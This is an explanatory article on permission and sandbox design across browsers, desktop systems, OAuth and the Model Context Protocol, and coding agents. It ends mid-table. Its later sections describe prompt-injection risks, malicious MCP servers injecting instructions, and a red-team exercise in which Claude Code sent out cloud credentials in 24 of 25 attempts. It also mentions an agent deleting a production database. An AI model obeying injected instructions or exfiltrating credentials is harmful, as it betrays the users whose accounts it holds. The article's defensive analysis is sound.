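All of these measures restrict requests that a site starts. Google's newest approach lets the user start the request by clicking a button that the browser draws inside the page. Chrome 144 added a button for location in January 2026, and Chrome 151 added one for the camera and microphone. When the user clicks it, Chrome asks for permission and then passes the location or video to the page. If the user had blocked the site earlier, Chrome offers to reverse that decision, so the user doesn't have to search through the settings.

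The site can style the button, but Chrome requires readable colours, a minimum size and no transparency, so that a site can't easily disguise it. Chrome for Developers' *Introducing the &lt;geolocation&gt; HTML element* (2026) adds that the click is a strong enough sign of intent for Chrome to skip its quiet treatment. Android 17's location button works on the same principle.

Several companies tested an earlier version. At Cisco, about 10% of people who had first refused access later granted it through ordinary prompts, compared with more than 65% through the button, according to Viana and Le (2026), in *Introducing the &lt;usermedia&gt; HTML element*. Zoom recorded 46.9% fewer failures to start a camera or microphone, but according to Chrome for Developers' *Rethink web permissions* (2025), it compared its users before and after the change, so something else may have contributed. In a randomised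 comparison by the Brazilian property site ZapImóveis, 54.4% of users who had earlier refused access to their location granted it when they later tried to use a feature that needed it.

These companies want people to grant access, and they counted grants as successes. But someone who presses a camera button while joining a video call almost certainly wants the camera on, so a higher grant rate is better evidence of a good outcome here than for prompts that appeared when a page loaded.

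Other browser makers have not adopted the buttons. Apple and Mozilla objected that a single button for every kind of permission would be too complicated, and Google replaced it with separate ones. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) for the camera and microphone button listed Mozilla as still considering it and had no position from Apple's browser engine team. In the same discussion, Jan-Ivar Bruaroey, who wrote Mozilla's article on one-time permissions, asked whether a site could use the button to get permission before it needed the camera. That would weaken the button's main attraction, which is that it links the request to the moment of use.

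### Why people stop noticing warnings

Repeated prompts wear people down partly through habituation, a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. Much of the research is about security warnings, the pages browsers show when a site may be dangerous or a connection can't be trusted.

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues repeatedly showed the same warnings to people in a brain scanner. Activity in the brain areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and then kept falling. The drop was much smaller when the warning's appearance changed.

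A later study, *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), also looked at behaviour, because less activity in the visual system doesn't prove that people make worse decisions. It combined brain scans with eye tracking over a five-day working week, and found that attention to the warnings declined but partly recovered between days. It also included a three-week experiment in which people saw permission warnings while installing apps on their phones. People heeded these warnings less as the weeks went by, and again the decline was slower when the design varied.

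Warnings can still work despite habituation. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past 33% of warnings about untrusted connections in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. The warnings' appearance may explain some of that gap, and so may how long each browser kept a user's decision to trust a site. Firefox saved the decision by default, whereas Chrome discarded it when the session ended and so showed the same warning again. Keeping decisions only briefly limits the harm from a bad one, but it also produces more of the repetition that makes people careless.

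Later designs were better at changing users' behavior. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie et al., 2015) tested a new connection warning for Chrome that made the safe choice a prominent button and put the option to proceed behind an extra step. The share of users who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points, but the paper reports that the warning failed in its other goal of being understood. The design worked by steering users, which is reasonable when one choice is usually right. No single choice is usually right for camera requests, so a prompt that steered everyone to "Never allow" would break video calls.

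Habituation also can't explain every refused prompt. Over ten days, 41% of Chrome desktop users who saw any notification prompt saw only one. *Websites Need Your Permission Too* (2024), which combined data from more than 100 million Chrome installations with 25,706 survey responses, found that most people gave a rational reason for their decision. Badly timed prompts do harm even the first time someone sees one. Bilogrevic and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which people interrupted mid-task made twice as many errors as people interrupted between tasks.

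### Browser extensions

Extensions are small programs that add features to the browser, and many work on other companies' websites. An extension with permission for every site can read the user's email and bank pages, so it could do far more damage than an ordinary web page. Chrome gives extension developers two ways to request less access.

The first is optional permissions, which the developer lists in the extension's manifest. The extension requests them only when the user turns on a feature that needs them, and the request must follow a user action such as a click. A shopping extension could start with access to one store and ask for a second when the user adds it. The extension can give up a permission later, though Chrome will usually restore it on request without asking the user again.

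The second, called activeTab, needs no prompt. When the user clicks the extension's icon, the extension can read and change the page in that tab until the user closes the tab or moves to a different origin. A translation extension can work this way, because the user clicks whenever a page needs translating. A password manager that automatically offers to fill in login forms can't, because it has to detect the form before the user clicks.

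## Desktop systems: choosing a file as a way of granting access

Desktop programs have traditionally run with all of their user's access, so a photo editor can open a tax return. A fixed list of permissions doesn't solve this, because people keep files wherever they like and nobody knows in advance which ones a program will need. macOS and many Linux programs instead treat choosing a file in the "Open" window as granting access to it. Android's photo picker works the same way, but desktop systems adopted the idea about a decade earlier.

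### How a trusted file picker works

Seaborn (2005), in *Call-return interface for file choosers?*, explained the idea to the developers of GTK, a toolkit for building Linux programs. In his example, somebody downloads a spreadsheet that exploits a bug in the spreadsheet program and takes control of it. If the program has all of the user's access, the attacker can read the user's private keys and send them away. With a trusted picker, the attacker has much less to work with:

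1. The program starts in a sandbox. It can use the spreadsheet that the user opened, but none of the user's other files.
2. When the user clicks "Open", the program can't list any folders itself, so it asks a separate process outside the sandbox to show a picker.
3. That process can read all of the user's files. Only the user can enter a file name in its window.
4. The user chooses a file or cancels.
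5. The program receives a handle to the chosen file and nothing else. The handle is a capability.

Security engineers call such a picker a powerbox. To the user it looks like any other file window.

In an ordinary system, choosing a file only tells the program which one to open, since the program already has permission to open them all. With a powerbox, choosing the file also gives the program permission to open it. A follow-up question such as "Allow this program to open budget.ods?" would only make users confirm the choice they had just made. Seaborn argued that such questions add no usable security because they train people to press "OK" every time, and later research on habituation to browser warnings supports him.

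A hijacked program can still open the picker unprompted, but the user would have to find and select the private keys for no apparent reason. Seaborn's design also prevents the program from suggesting a file, since it could otherwise suggest the keys and the user might carelessly accept. The picker can't control what happens to a file once the user has chosen it, though, so a program with network access can send a copy anywhere.

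### macOS: the App Sandbox

Apple requires every app in the Mac App Store to run in a sandbox, according to Apple's *App Sandbox*. An app starts with access to a private folder, called a container, and can gain access to other files when the user selects them. According to Apple's *Accessing files from the macOS App Sandbox*, macOS shows the open and save panels in a separate process and extends the app's sandbox to whatever the user picks. Dragging a file onto the app's Dock icon has the same effect. The developer declares whether the app may only read the files that users select or also change them.

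This access ends when the app reports that it has finished with the file or when it quits. A text editor that reopens yesterday's documents needs access for longer, so macOS lets an app save a security-scoped bookmark, a stored record of its right to use a file. After a restart, the app turns the bookmark back into a file location and tells macOS when it starts and finishes using the file. The developer can make a bookmark read-only. Apple's procedure doesn't include asking the user whether the app may keep its access, so in practice the developer decides how long the grant lasts.

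Documents that refer to other files are harder to handle. In the developer forum thread *Accessing linked files when sandboxed*, a developer complained that users would have to approve each linked file separately, and asked for a way to show them a single list instead. The reply was that users had to pick the files in an open panel, and the app could then copy them into its private folder. Copying avoids later requests, but the copies go out of date when somebody edits the originals. Apple has since documented two partial remedies. An app can declare related file types, so that opening a film could also give the app access to its subtitles, and a project document can store bookmarks to the files it uses.

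### Linux: Flatpak's portals

Flatpak packages Linux programs and runs them in sandboxes. By default, a program has no network connection and can't see the user's files, according to Flatpak's *Sandbox Permissions*. It can use portals, services outside the sandbox that open files, print or take screenshots on its behalf. The file portal is a powerbox. Common toolkits, including GTK3 and Qt5, contact it automatically when a program opens a window for choosing a file, so many developers don't have to change their code. The file the user chooses then appears in a special folder inside the sandbox. GNOME's *Flatpak* (2018) lists commands that show which programs can access which files and that withdraw a file from the portal.

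Flatpak has a similar portal for USB devices. A package lists the kinds of device its program may access, so a scanning program can't detect the user's security key. When the program requests a scanner, the portal prompts the user and, if the user agrees, returns a file descriptor for that device. This prompt is needed because the program, rather than the user, selected the device.

Developers can bypass the file portal by declaring fixed permissions in the package, which can cover the user's whole home folder or nearly the whole disk. When the first portals appeared, most Flatpak programs had permissions this broad, according to GNOME (2016). The file window in LibreOffice, an office suite, worked without a portal because the package could read everything. Flatseal is a tool for editing these permissions. Its documentation describes them as "holes in the sandbox", but also explains that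 they exist so that developers can package old programs without changing them.

A single broken feature can tempt a packager to grant broad access. In the forum thread *Filesystem permissions*, someone had packaged a WhatsApp program that handled attachments correctly through the portal. Its download window didn't use the portal and showed no files, because the program had no access to any. The packager couldn't fix the underlying software and asked whether to grant access to the whole file system. Another user suggested calling the portal directly, which takes more work but keeps the sandbox intact. Flatpak advises developers to use portals where possible and otherwise to request access to single folders, read-only if they can. Flathub, a site that distributes Flatpak programs, also restricts which permissions packages may use.

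### How long should a program keep a chosen file?

A Flatpak program keeps access to a chosen file indefinitely, even after a restart. gentoo-root (2024) objected to this in *Once a file is opened with FileChooser, the permissions remain permanently*, after sending a file through the messaging program Telegram. Telegram could read any later version of the file at the same location, although the user meant to share it only once. The system also kept the names of shared files after the user deleted the files.

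Other contributors replied that programs need lasting access to offer a list of recent files or restore the previous session. Most programs use the toolkit's file window and never call the portal directly, so they have no simple way to request shorter access. A maintainer wrote in October 2024 that permanent access was a design decision, and that apps and users expected it.

Both sides have a point, because choosing a file shows which file the user means but not how long the program should have access to it. A text editor needs the file again the next day, while a messaging program usually doesn't. gentoo-root suggested that the portal keep the list of recent files itself and let a program reopen only the files on that list. This would end old grants without asking the user any new questions, but existing programs would have to change.

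### Extending the idea to cameras and other devices

*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) applied the same principle to cameras, location, text messages and the clipboard. In this design, a program reserves a space in its window and the operating system draws a button there. When the user clicks the camera button, a trusted component takes the photo and hands it to the program. The program never controls the camera, so it can't delay the photo until the camera is pointing at something else.

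The design depends on the click being genuine. The system accepts a click only if the button is opaque, fully visible and has stayed in one place for at least 200 milliseconds, so a program can't slide it under the pointer just before the user clicks. Programs can't generate clicks for each other, and an advertisement inside a program can't show a working button unless that program permits it. Familiar actions such as pressing Ctrl-V to paste also grant access.

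The user's action often determines the lifetime as well:

| Type of access | Example | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| One-time | Taking a photo | When the program receives the photo |
| Session | Recording a video | When the user stops recording or closes the program |
| Scheduled | Sending a monthly text message about the rent | Between the times or places that the user has set |
| Permanent | Replacing the phone's text-message app | When the user withdraws it |

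Roesner and colleagues examined 100 popular Android apps to find out how often programs need permanent access. They judged that 91 needed sensitive access only in direct response to a user's action. Of the other nine, three could use scheduled access, one could display the information without reading it, and five needed permanent access. They counted only access that the apps needed for their intended functions, which excluded location requests that served only advertising.

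The team also reviewed 631 known vulnerabilities in Chrome and Firefox, of which 70 (11%) were relevant. It concluded that the design would rule out 36 of the 44 relevant ones in Chrome and 25 of the 26 in Firefox. The researchers based this on their own analysis of bug reports, not on attacks against a working system.

Their two surveys suggest that many people already expect computers to work this way. In the first, over 40% of 139 people wrongly believed that a program could read the clipboard only when the user pasted something. In the second, most of the 186 people thought an app couldn't use the camera or send texts until they pressed the relevant button. Most did know that apps could read their location at other times, and they minded this less. Over 80% of the second group were men and 92% had used a smartphone, so the results may not hold for everyone.

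An experiment in the first survey tested a rival design, in which the program drew its own copy and paste buttons and the system only labelled the mouse pointer with what each button did. When the button and the label did not match, people followed the button in 87% of trials, and 61% said they had never noticed the label. This is good evidence that the system should draw the whole button.

*Tap-Wave-Rub* (2013), which proposed gestures such as tapping or waving a phone instead, criticised the design for requiring changes to the operating system and to apps, and a separate component for each type of resource. The camera component took only about 30 lines of code, and adapting Microsoft Word took about 145. Persuading thousands of developers to adopt the buttons would be harder. Android 17 and Chrome now offer system-drawn buttons of this kind, although both still show a permission dialog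 the first time someone clicks.

An application can also trick a user into making a genuine click. Roesner and colleagues give the example of a noughts-and-crosses game that uses location buttons as its circles. They argue that prompts are open to similar tricks, and that such blatant deception would expose the developer to legal action.

### Asking when the program attempts access

Many programs never use a picker or a portal. Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, has an optional feature that puts prompts in front of programs packaged as snaps, its own sandboxed format. Such packages often have permission to use nearly everything in the user's home folder. Calder, in *Permissions Prompting*, describes what happens when a video editor tries to open a film:

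1. AppArmor, a part of the Linux kernel that enforces limits on programs, holds the attempt and notifies the service that manages snaps.
2. The service looks for a stored rule that covers the file. If it finds one, it applies it without asking.
3. Otherwise the user sees a dialog and decides whether to allow the access, for which files or folders, and for how long.
4. AppArmor then lets the attempt continue or blocks it. The service stores the answer as a rule unless the user chose "once".

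The main advantage is that the program doesn't have to be written to work with the system. But when a program tries to access a file, the attempt doesn't show whether the user asked for it. The user may have just asked for that film, or the program may be searching the folder on its own, and the user has to work out which. Calder makes the same contrast with portals, where the user's intent is clear. Files opened through a portal don't trigger these prompts.

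The prompts only cover access that the package would otherwise have had automatically, which is why Calder calls the feature "a filter, rather than a hole punch". For example, if a text editor's package doesn't allow it to open hidden folders, the editor still can't open them and the user gets no prompt. Many code editors need files all over the system, so their developers often ship them without this sandbox. When Ubuntu introduced the prompts in 2024, it left them off by default because the user experience needed more work. In 2026, they were still experimental in Ubuntu 26.04, but they also covered the camera and microphone.

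Deno, which runs JavaScript programs outside a browser, asks for permission in a similar way. According to Deno's *Security and permissions*, a program starts without access to files, the network or environment variables, which often hold passwords. The user can grant access in advance, for example to one folder or one web address. If the program tries to access anything else, Deno pauses and asks in the terminal. The user types "y" to allow that access, "n" to refuse, or a capital "A" to allow everything in the category. A user tired of questions about individual addresses can therefore grant access to the whole network with a single key.

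The prompt shows the address but not which code requested it. This matters because JavaScript programs typically include libraries written by many strangers, and Deno gives all code in the same thread the same permissions. If a user approves a connection for the main program, a malicious library can use it too. Deno can record which code triggered each request, but this is off by default because it slows programs down.

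Some Deno permissions make the limits on others almost meaningless. A program with permission to start other programs can escape the sandbox, because Deno's limits don't apply to the programs it starts. If it is allowed to start Deno itself, it can launch a second copy with every permission. Deno advises treating unrestricted permission to run programs as equivalent to full access.

### When nobody can choose, or somebody chooses too much

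A backup program has to read files while its user is asleep, so it can't rely on a file picker. On a Mac, the user must turn on full disk access for it in the system settings, and the app can't obtain this access through code. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* recommends a separate authorisation, possibly when the app starts, for background use that doesn't follow a click. For servers, Calder suggests writing the access rules beforehand. A program that converts videos, for example, could have access only to the video folder and would never need to ask for permission.

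Users can also grant more access than an app needs. When someone selects a folder on a Mac, the app gets everything inside it, including subfolders. The same is true of a folder shared with an AI agent. Selecting the whole home folder is quicker than selecting twenty linked files, but it exposes most of what the sandbox was protecting. macOS separately protects the containers of sandboxed apps, but if the user lets an unsandboxed app into one container, the app can read all of them until it quits.

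Command-line tools have a different problem, because people tell them which file to use by typing its name. *Sandboxing a Command Line Tool With Paths As Arguments* explains that a sandboxed tool on a Mac can't show an open panel, and a typed name gives it no right to the file. The developer worked around this by showing the panel in a companion app and passing the resulting access to the tool.

### The confused deputy

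A typed name can also do harm when the program already has rights of its own, as in the compiler story that gave the confused deputy its name. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), calls the story nearly true and places it about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

In Hardy's version, the compiler kept its statistics in a folder that also contained the company's billing records. A user named the billing file as the place for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the file.

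None of the obvious fixes worked well. The compiler couldn't reject every file in that folder, because some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. A check for the billing file would have missed other sensitive files, including any added later. Tymshare added a way for a program to specify whether it was using its own rights or its user's, but some programs soon needed more than two sets of rights. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

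Hardy's solution was to give the program two capabilities, one from the user for the output file and a separate one for the statistics. A file picker gives users of graphical interfaces the same protection, because the program receives the file's name together with the right to use it and doesn't have to rely on its own access.

But a picker controls only the access granted through it, and a sandboxed program can often use helpers that have much more access than it does. Some Flatpak programs are allowed to use a Linux file service that runs outside the sandbox. Flatpak warns that they can then read and write anything the service can reach, which may include the user's Google Drive. A Deno user can limit a program to starting only Git, the version-control tool. This is safer than letting it start anything, but Git runs with all of the user's access, and the program controls which Git commands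 run.

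## Online accounts: asking for wider scopes through OAuth and the Model Context Protocol

A file picker limits what a program can reach on the user's computer, but much of the data people want programs to use is in online accounts. A local sandbox can't control what happens on Google's or GitHub's servers, so the service has to enforce the limits. Many services do this through OAuth, a standard that lets people give an app part of their access to an account without sharing their password. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for how agents find and call tools, builds on OAuth and lets an agent's software request more access during a task.

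### Tokens instead of passwords

Suppose a travel app needs to read a user's Google calendar. If the user gave it their Google password, it could also read their email, and they could stop it only by changing the password. With OAuth, the app sends the user to Google's login page, which lists the access the app has requested. If the user agrees, Google issues an access token, which the app attaches to every later request. The token covers only certain scopes, which GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* defines as named groups of permissions. One scope might cover reading calendars and another changing them.

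The service defines its list of scopes in advance, so users can grant only what the list offers. A token also can't exceed the access of the user who approved it. After the user consents, the app and the service exchange data directly. *OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026) points out that this leaves users with little idea of when an app fetches their data.

### Adding scopes one at a time

An app can request scopes as it needs them instead of all at once. Google's *Requesting additional permissions* describes an app that can save music playlists to Google Drive. At sign-in, the app requests only basic information about the user. It asks for access to Drive only when the user first saves a playlist. Google calls this incremental authorization and recommends it to developers who suspect that a long consent screen is driving people away.

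When an app asks for more access, services differ in what they show the user. GitHub shows how the new permissions differ from the current ones. A draft OAuth standard by Denniss recommends hiding scopes that the user has already granted, or at least marking them as approved. Google showed the old scopes again alongside the new one, and the developer of an email app complained in GMass' *OAuth incremental authorization is useless* that this could scare people off. The full list reminds users how much the app can now do, but it makes the one item they have to decide on harder to find. Marking the old scopes as approved would keep the reminder while making the new scope easy to find.

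### How an agent asks for another scope

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as one for searching a company's files, and an MCP client is the part of an agent's application that connects to it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the revision of July 28, 2026, sets out how clients get access to servers over the internet. Suppose an agent has to read some notes in an online file store and save a summary there:

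1. The client contacts the server without a token. The server refuses and names the scope it requires, `files:read`. The client opens the login page in the user's browser, the user agrees, and the client receives a token. This is the agent's baseline.
2. The agent reads the notes and then calls the tool that saves a file. Its token doesn't cover writing, so the server refuses with the error `insufficient_scope` and names the missing scope, `files:write`.
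3. The client adds `files:write` to the scopes it requested earlier and sends the user back to approve the combined set.
4. The user consents, and the client receives a new token for reading and writing.
5. The client repeats the call. If the server still refuses after a few tries, the client should treat the refusal as permanent.

The standard calls this step-up authorization. The server specifies the missing scope, so an injected instruction can trigger a request but can't control its wording. However, the user may learn only that the agent is requesting permission to write files, because the flow doesn't require an explanation of which file or why.

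The size of the baseline depends on the server's developer. If the first refusal doesn't name a scope, the client requests every scope on a list that the server publishes. The list should contain only the scopes that basic use requires, but if the developer lists every scope, clients will request them all at the start.

Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes how step 3 went wrong in a test of the official TypeScript software kit. The server had separate scopes for reading and changing employee data. When the agent tried to make a change, the client requested only the writing scope and lost the reading scope. The next read triggered a request that lost the writing scope, and the browser opened consent pages in an endless loop. The standard hadn't specified whether clients should merge scopes or replace them. Tabata's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) explains that under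 the July revision, clients should keep the earlier scopes. This should prevent the loop, but each approval now leaves the agent with a broader token, and the flow has no step for giving a scope back once the summary is saved.

### Who supports it

MCP is widely used. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits, though Anthropic's own products did not yet support the new revision at the time. The official Ruby kit now fully supports the revision, according to the Model Context Protocol project.

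Clients differ in how well they support step-up. GitHub's MCP server requests missing scopes on demand when a client connects through OAuth. *Scaling GitHub for your Agents* (Morrow, 2026) describes how GitHub worked on this with the code editor VS Code, so that a new installation can start with the editor's existing GitHub token and request more scopes when necessary. In Cursor, another editor, a user found no way to approve an extra scope during a session and had to log out and start again, according to a February bug report, *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026).

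Authorization is optional in MCP, and most servers don't use OAuth, so they can't ask for wider scopes through it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live servers on the internet. About 30% used OAuth, 29% used fixed tokens or keys, and 41% let anyone use their tools. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 380 of 414 audited servers lacked OAuth, and that 687 tools could run system commands without requiring a login. Many open servers hold nothing of value, and most of those that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations. But one gave access to more than 5,000 of a company's internal records, including customers' names and addresses.

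### One GitHub task and three credentials

MCP's authorization rules don't cover servers that run on the user's computer and exchange messages directly with the client. These servers take their credentials from the environment they run in. For GitHub, the credential is often a personal access token, which the user creates on GitHub's website and pastes into a settings file.

In the example from Parkinson and colleagues, an agent that only had to summarise one repository's issues held a classic token with the `repo` scope, which gave it dozens of tools it didn't need. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, that scope covers code, webhooks, collaborators and an organisation's team memberships. The document lists no scope for reading only one private repository's issues. Public repositories are easier, since a token with no scopes can already read public information.

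A fine-grained token fits the task much better. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, the user can limit it to reading issues in one repository and set an expiry date. The token can still read every public repository, so the agent may come across malicious instructions there. But those instructions couldn't make it read the user's private repositories, as happened in the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated.

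GitHub (2026) describes how its MCP server treats each kind of credential:

| Credential | What it reaches | When a tool needs more access |
|---|---|---|
| Classic token with `repo` | Every repository the user can access, for reading and writing | The server hides the tool |
| Fine-grained token | Chosen repositories and permissions, plus reading all public repositories | The server shows the tool, but GitHub refuses the call |
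| OAuth token | The scopes the user has approved so far | The server names the missing scope, and the client can ask the user |

Only OAuth gives the agent a way to ask for wider access. With a fine-grained token, the user has to predict what the agent will need. If the agent then needs write access to fix a build, the user must go back to GitHub's website and arrange it. Creating a separate token for each task soon becomes impractical, because GitHub allows each user only 50. Fine-grained tokens also can't cover several organisations at once or be used to contribute to public projects that the user doesn't belong to, so many open-source programmers still need classic tokens.

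Step-up removes the need to predict which scopes an agent will need, but it can't make a scope narrower. An agent that moves from public information to a single private repository would still get the `repo` scope, which gives it write access to all private repositories the user can write to. Parkinson and colleagues, who propose putting a price on extra access, mention GitHub Apps as a better fit. A GitHub App is a separate way of connecting software to GitHub, and it can obtain tokens that last an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions.

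Users rarely narrow access themselves. GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode, but Morrow reports that only about 17% of users turned it on. The mode removes tools from the agent's list but doesn't reduce the token's permissions. Morrow also reports that many users stored their tokens in plain text where the agent could read them, so an agent that can run commands could bypass the MCP server and use the token directly.

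### Scopes that cover more than the task

TripIt, an app that organises travel plans, needs the bookings in a user's email. Gmail has no scope for bookings, so such an app has to request access to every message. Li and colleagues examined 62 apps that connect to Google accounts and judged that 50 (81%) requested more access than they needed. They inferred the needs from each app's description, so the exact share is uncertain.

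Google's list of scopes is only part of the reason apps request more access than they need. *The Curious Case of the PDF Converter that Likes Mozart* (2016) studied 100 apps for Google Drive, which already let apps request access to single files. But 76 of the apps requested access to everything in the user's Drive, and 64 of those could have worked with less. Some developers were probably careless, and others may have wanted the data.

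Adding more scopes has drawbacks too. Microsoft 365 has a much finer list, and *Lost in Permissions* (2026) found more than 300 different permissions among 1,069 apps, with several apps requesting over 20 each. Few people could judge a consent screen that long. Apps used at a real organisation tended to request fewer permissions than those in Microsoft's public marketplace, probably in part because administrators had filtered them.

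Li and colleagues propose filtering the data on the user's device. Their program fetches the email, picks out the bookings and passes only those to the app. This relies on few apps needing access at all hours. Of the 62 apps, 36 needed data only when the user did something, 7 needed it only during setup, and 19 needed it on a schedule but could usually wait until the device was on. In a test with 100 people, participants were 56% to 78% less likely to refuse these narrower requests than ordinary ones. But app developers would have to add a new login option, and those who profit from the extra data have little reason to do so.

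### Consent phishing

In consent phishing, an attacker sets up an app with a harmless-looking name and persuades people to approve it. The login page and consent screen are both real, so a strong password and a second login step don't protect users, who have to judge whether the app is legitimate. If they approve it, the attacker receives a valid token.

MCP made this harder by letting clients register themselves automatically. A service can't know every agent application in advance, so many MCP servers accept a registration from any program that sends one. GitHub rejected this approach, partly because it did not reliably identify the app requesting access. Zhou and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit such a registration and lure someone to a crafted authorization link to try to capture the code that the client would exchange for a token. They tested 119 servers that used OAuth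 and found at least one security flaw in each, 325 in all. Flaws in automatic registration affected 96.6% of the servers.

These figures count weaknesses and don't show how many people were harmed. The researchers could test only 119 of the 2,428 servers with OAuth, and all 119 allowed automatic registration, so the rate for other servers may be lower. The July revision of MCP discourages automatic registration and recommends that clients identify themselves by a web address that the service can check, though this doesn't show that the address's owner is honest. Step-up may also make phishing easier, because people whose agents regularly open consent pages mid-task have less reason to be suspicious of another one.

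### Access that nobody ends

GitHub (2022) acknowledged when it introduced fine-grained tokens that its classic tokens can last forever. GitHub does remove a token that hasn't been used for a year. Li and colleagues report that most OAuth services withdraw an app's access only if the app hasn't fetched data for six months, and that a few never withdraw it. This rule is weaker than Android's, which resets an app's permissions when the user stops opening it. An online app that checks the user's email every night keeps its access for years after the user has forgotten about it.

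Shorter-lived tokens only partly solve this. GitHub's remote MCP server uses them, and the client renews them automatically, according to GitHub (2025). This limits how long a thief can use a copied token, but the agent keeps its access until somebody withdraws it.

A scope can also remain active hours after the reason for granting it has passed. WorkOS, which sells login software, describes an agent that deletes a production database with a scope its user approved three hours earlier. Because the token is valid, MCP's step-up flow never starts, and the standard has no way to require the user to confirm the deletion. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that systems should check at each tool call whether the action fits what the user delegated, instead of relying on a broad credential from the start of the session. This would catch the deletion only if the reviewer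 could tell which actions fit.

### Tools that change after approval

A user who approves a remote tool is trusting code that its owner can replace at any time. *ETDI* (2025) gives the example of a wallpaper tool that keeps its name and version number but starts searching the user's documents for financial files and uploading them. Security researchers call this a rug pull. Clients typically don't recheck a tool's definition after the first approval, and *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that they don't alert users when the definition changes.

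Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, analysed all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry, of which 8,900 had published more than one version. Of those 8,900, 51.1% had changed what they advertised, and 40.6% had done so while keeping the same identifiers. More worryingly, 370 (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. Many of these changes must be harmless, since a rewritten description or a new hosting company would count. But the registry doesn't record tool definitions, so the figures also miss changes in what the tools do.

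*ProbeID* (2026) looked for such changes by repeating the same calls to tools on 16 servers over several weeks. Seven tools began to behave differently, although every server's recorded version number stayed the same. One of the seven reported current conditions, so its change was not suspicious. The paper also tested a check that compares a tool's answers with earlier ones. In a simulated rug pull, the check cut the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%, but it rejected only three of the seven tools that had changed outside the simulation. For most of the other four, it had just one earlier call to compare.

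Narrow scopes limit the damage when these checks fail. MCP servers must accept only tokens issued for them, so a rogue server shouldn't be able to use a token it receives at another server. However, 81 of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested also had access to accounts at outside services, and a server that turns malicious can use all of that access, regardless of what the agent asked for. It can also inject instructions into its answers, which the agent may carry out with its tokens for other services.

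## Coding agents: working inside a sandbox and asking to go beyond it

OAuth limits what an agent can do in an online account, but a coding agent does most of its work on the developer's computer. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the code editor Zed can each confine the agent's commands to the project folder, block network access, and let the agent request more access. They differ mainly in how much access a single approval grants.

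### Installing a package and running the tests

Take the failing test from the first example, which needed a missing library. Suppose the project is written in JavaScript, the library is in the npm package registry, and the agent is Claude Code. Anthropic's documentation describes the stages:

1. The developer turns on the sandbox, which is off by default, and chooses the mode that runs sandboxed commands without prompts.
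2. The agent runs the tests and uses commands to change the code. Sandboxed commands can write anywhere in the project folder except to a few protected files, so the developer sees no prompts.
3. The tests fail because the library is missing, and the agent runs npm's install command. npm tries to contact `registry.npmjs.org`, but the list of allowed hosts starts empty.
4. Claude Code holds the connection and shows the developer a prompt for that host. "Yes" allows it for the rest of the session, and "Yes, and don't ask again" allows it in future sessions too.
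5. The developer chooses "Yes". The download goes ahead, and the agent runs the tests again, still inside the sandbox.

In Claude Code's auto mode, an AI model reviews requests instead of the developer. Before running each command, the agent lists the hosts it needs. If the agent leaves one out, Claude Code refuses the connection and names the host, and the agent retries the command with that host added. Each approval lasts only while that one command runs, which is shorter than any grant the developer can give at the prompt. Such short grants are more practical when a model reviews them, because the developer doesn't have to approve the same host repeatedly.

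### How the system enforces the limits

The install command can start many other programs, including scripts that the library's author wrote. Rules about command names can't control all of them. Zed points out that a rule against commands beginning with `git` doesn't stop an agent from putting the same command in a script. In a sandbox, the operating system applies the limits to the running command, and every program that command starts inherits them.

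On macOS, all three products use Seatbelt, the system's built-in sandbox. On Linux they use Bubblewrap, a tool that gives a command its own view of the computer. The disk is read-only to the command, except for the folders it may change. Claude Code also puts the command on a separate network with no outside connection.

The command can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on its behalf. The proxy checks each requested host against the list of allowed hosts. It is the kind of helper that MIT's notes suggest. Tools that don't use the proxy, such as ordinary `ssh` and most database drivers, can't connect even to an allowed host, so developers often have to run them without the sandbox.

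By default, Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can't distinguish downloads from uploads. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may also be able to use an allowed host's name to reach a different host.

Limits on file access and network access depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out the user's private keys, while without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

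The default file limits mostly restrict writing. In Claude Code and Zed, sandboxed commands can read most of the disk, including files that contain passwords and keys. The main protection for those files is the network limit, which gets weaker with every host the developer allows. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. The prompt also told Claude to send away cloud credentials stored on the computer, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The defences in the model are designed to catch actions that go against the user's wishes, but here the user had entered the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would stop such an attack.

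Developers can stop commands from reading particular files. Claude Code can also mask a credential, so commands receive only a placeholder and the proxy inserts the real value into requests to approved hosts. An agent could use a GitHub token this way without being able to copy it. Masking requires the proxy to decrypt traffic, a setting that is still experimental. The developer also has to list each credential to protect.

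### Codex, Claude Code and Zed compared

The table draws on Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Zed's *Sandboxing*.

| Question | Codex | Claude Code | Zed |
|---|---|---|---|
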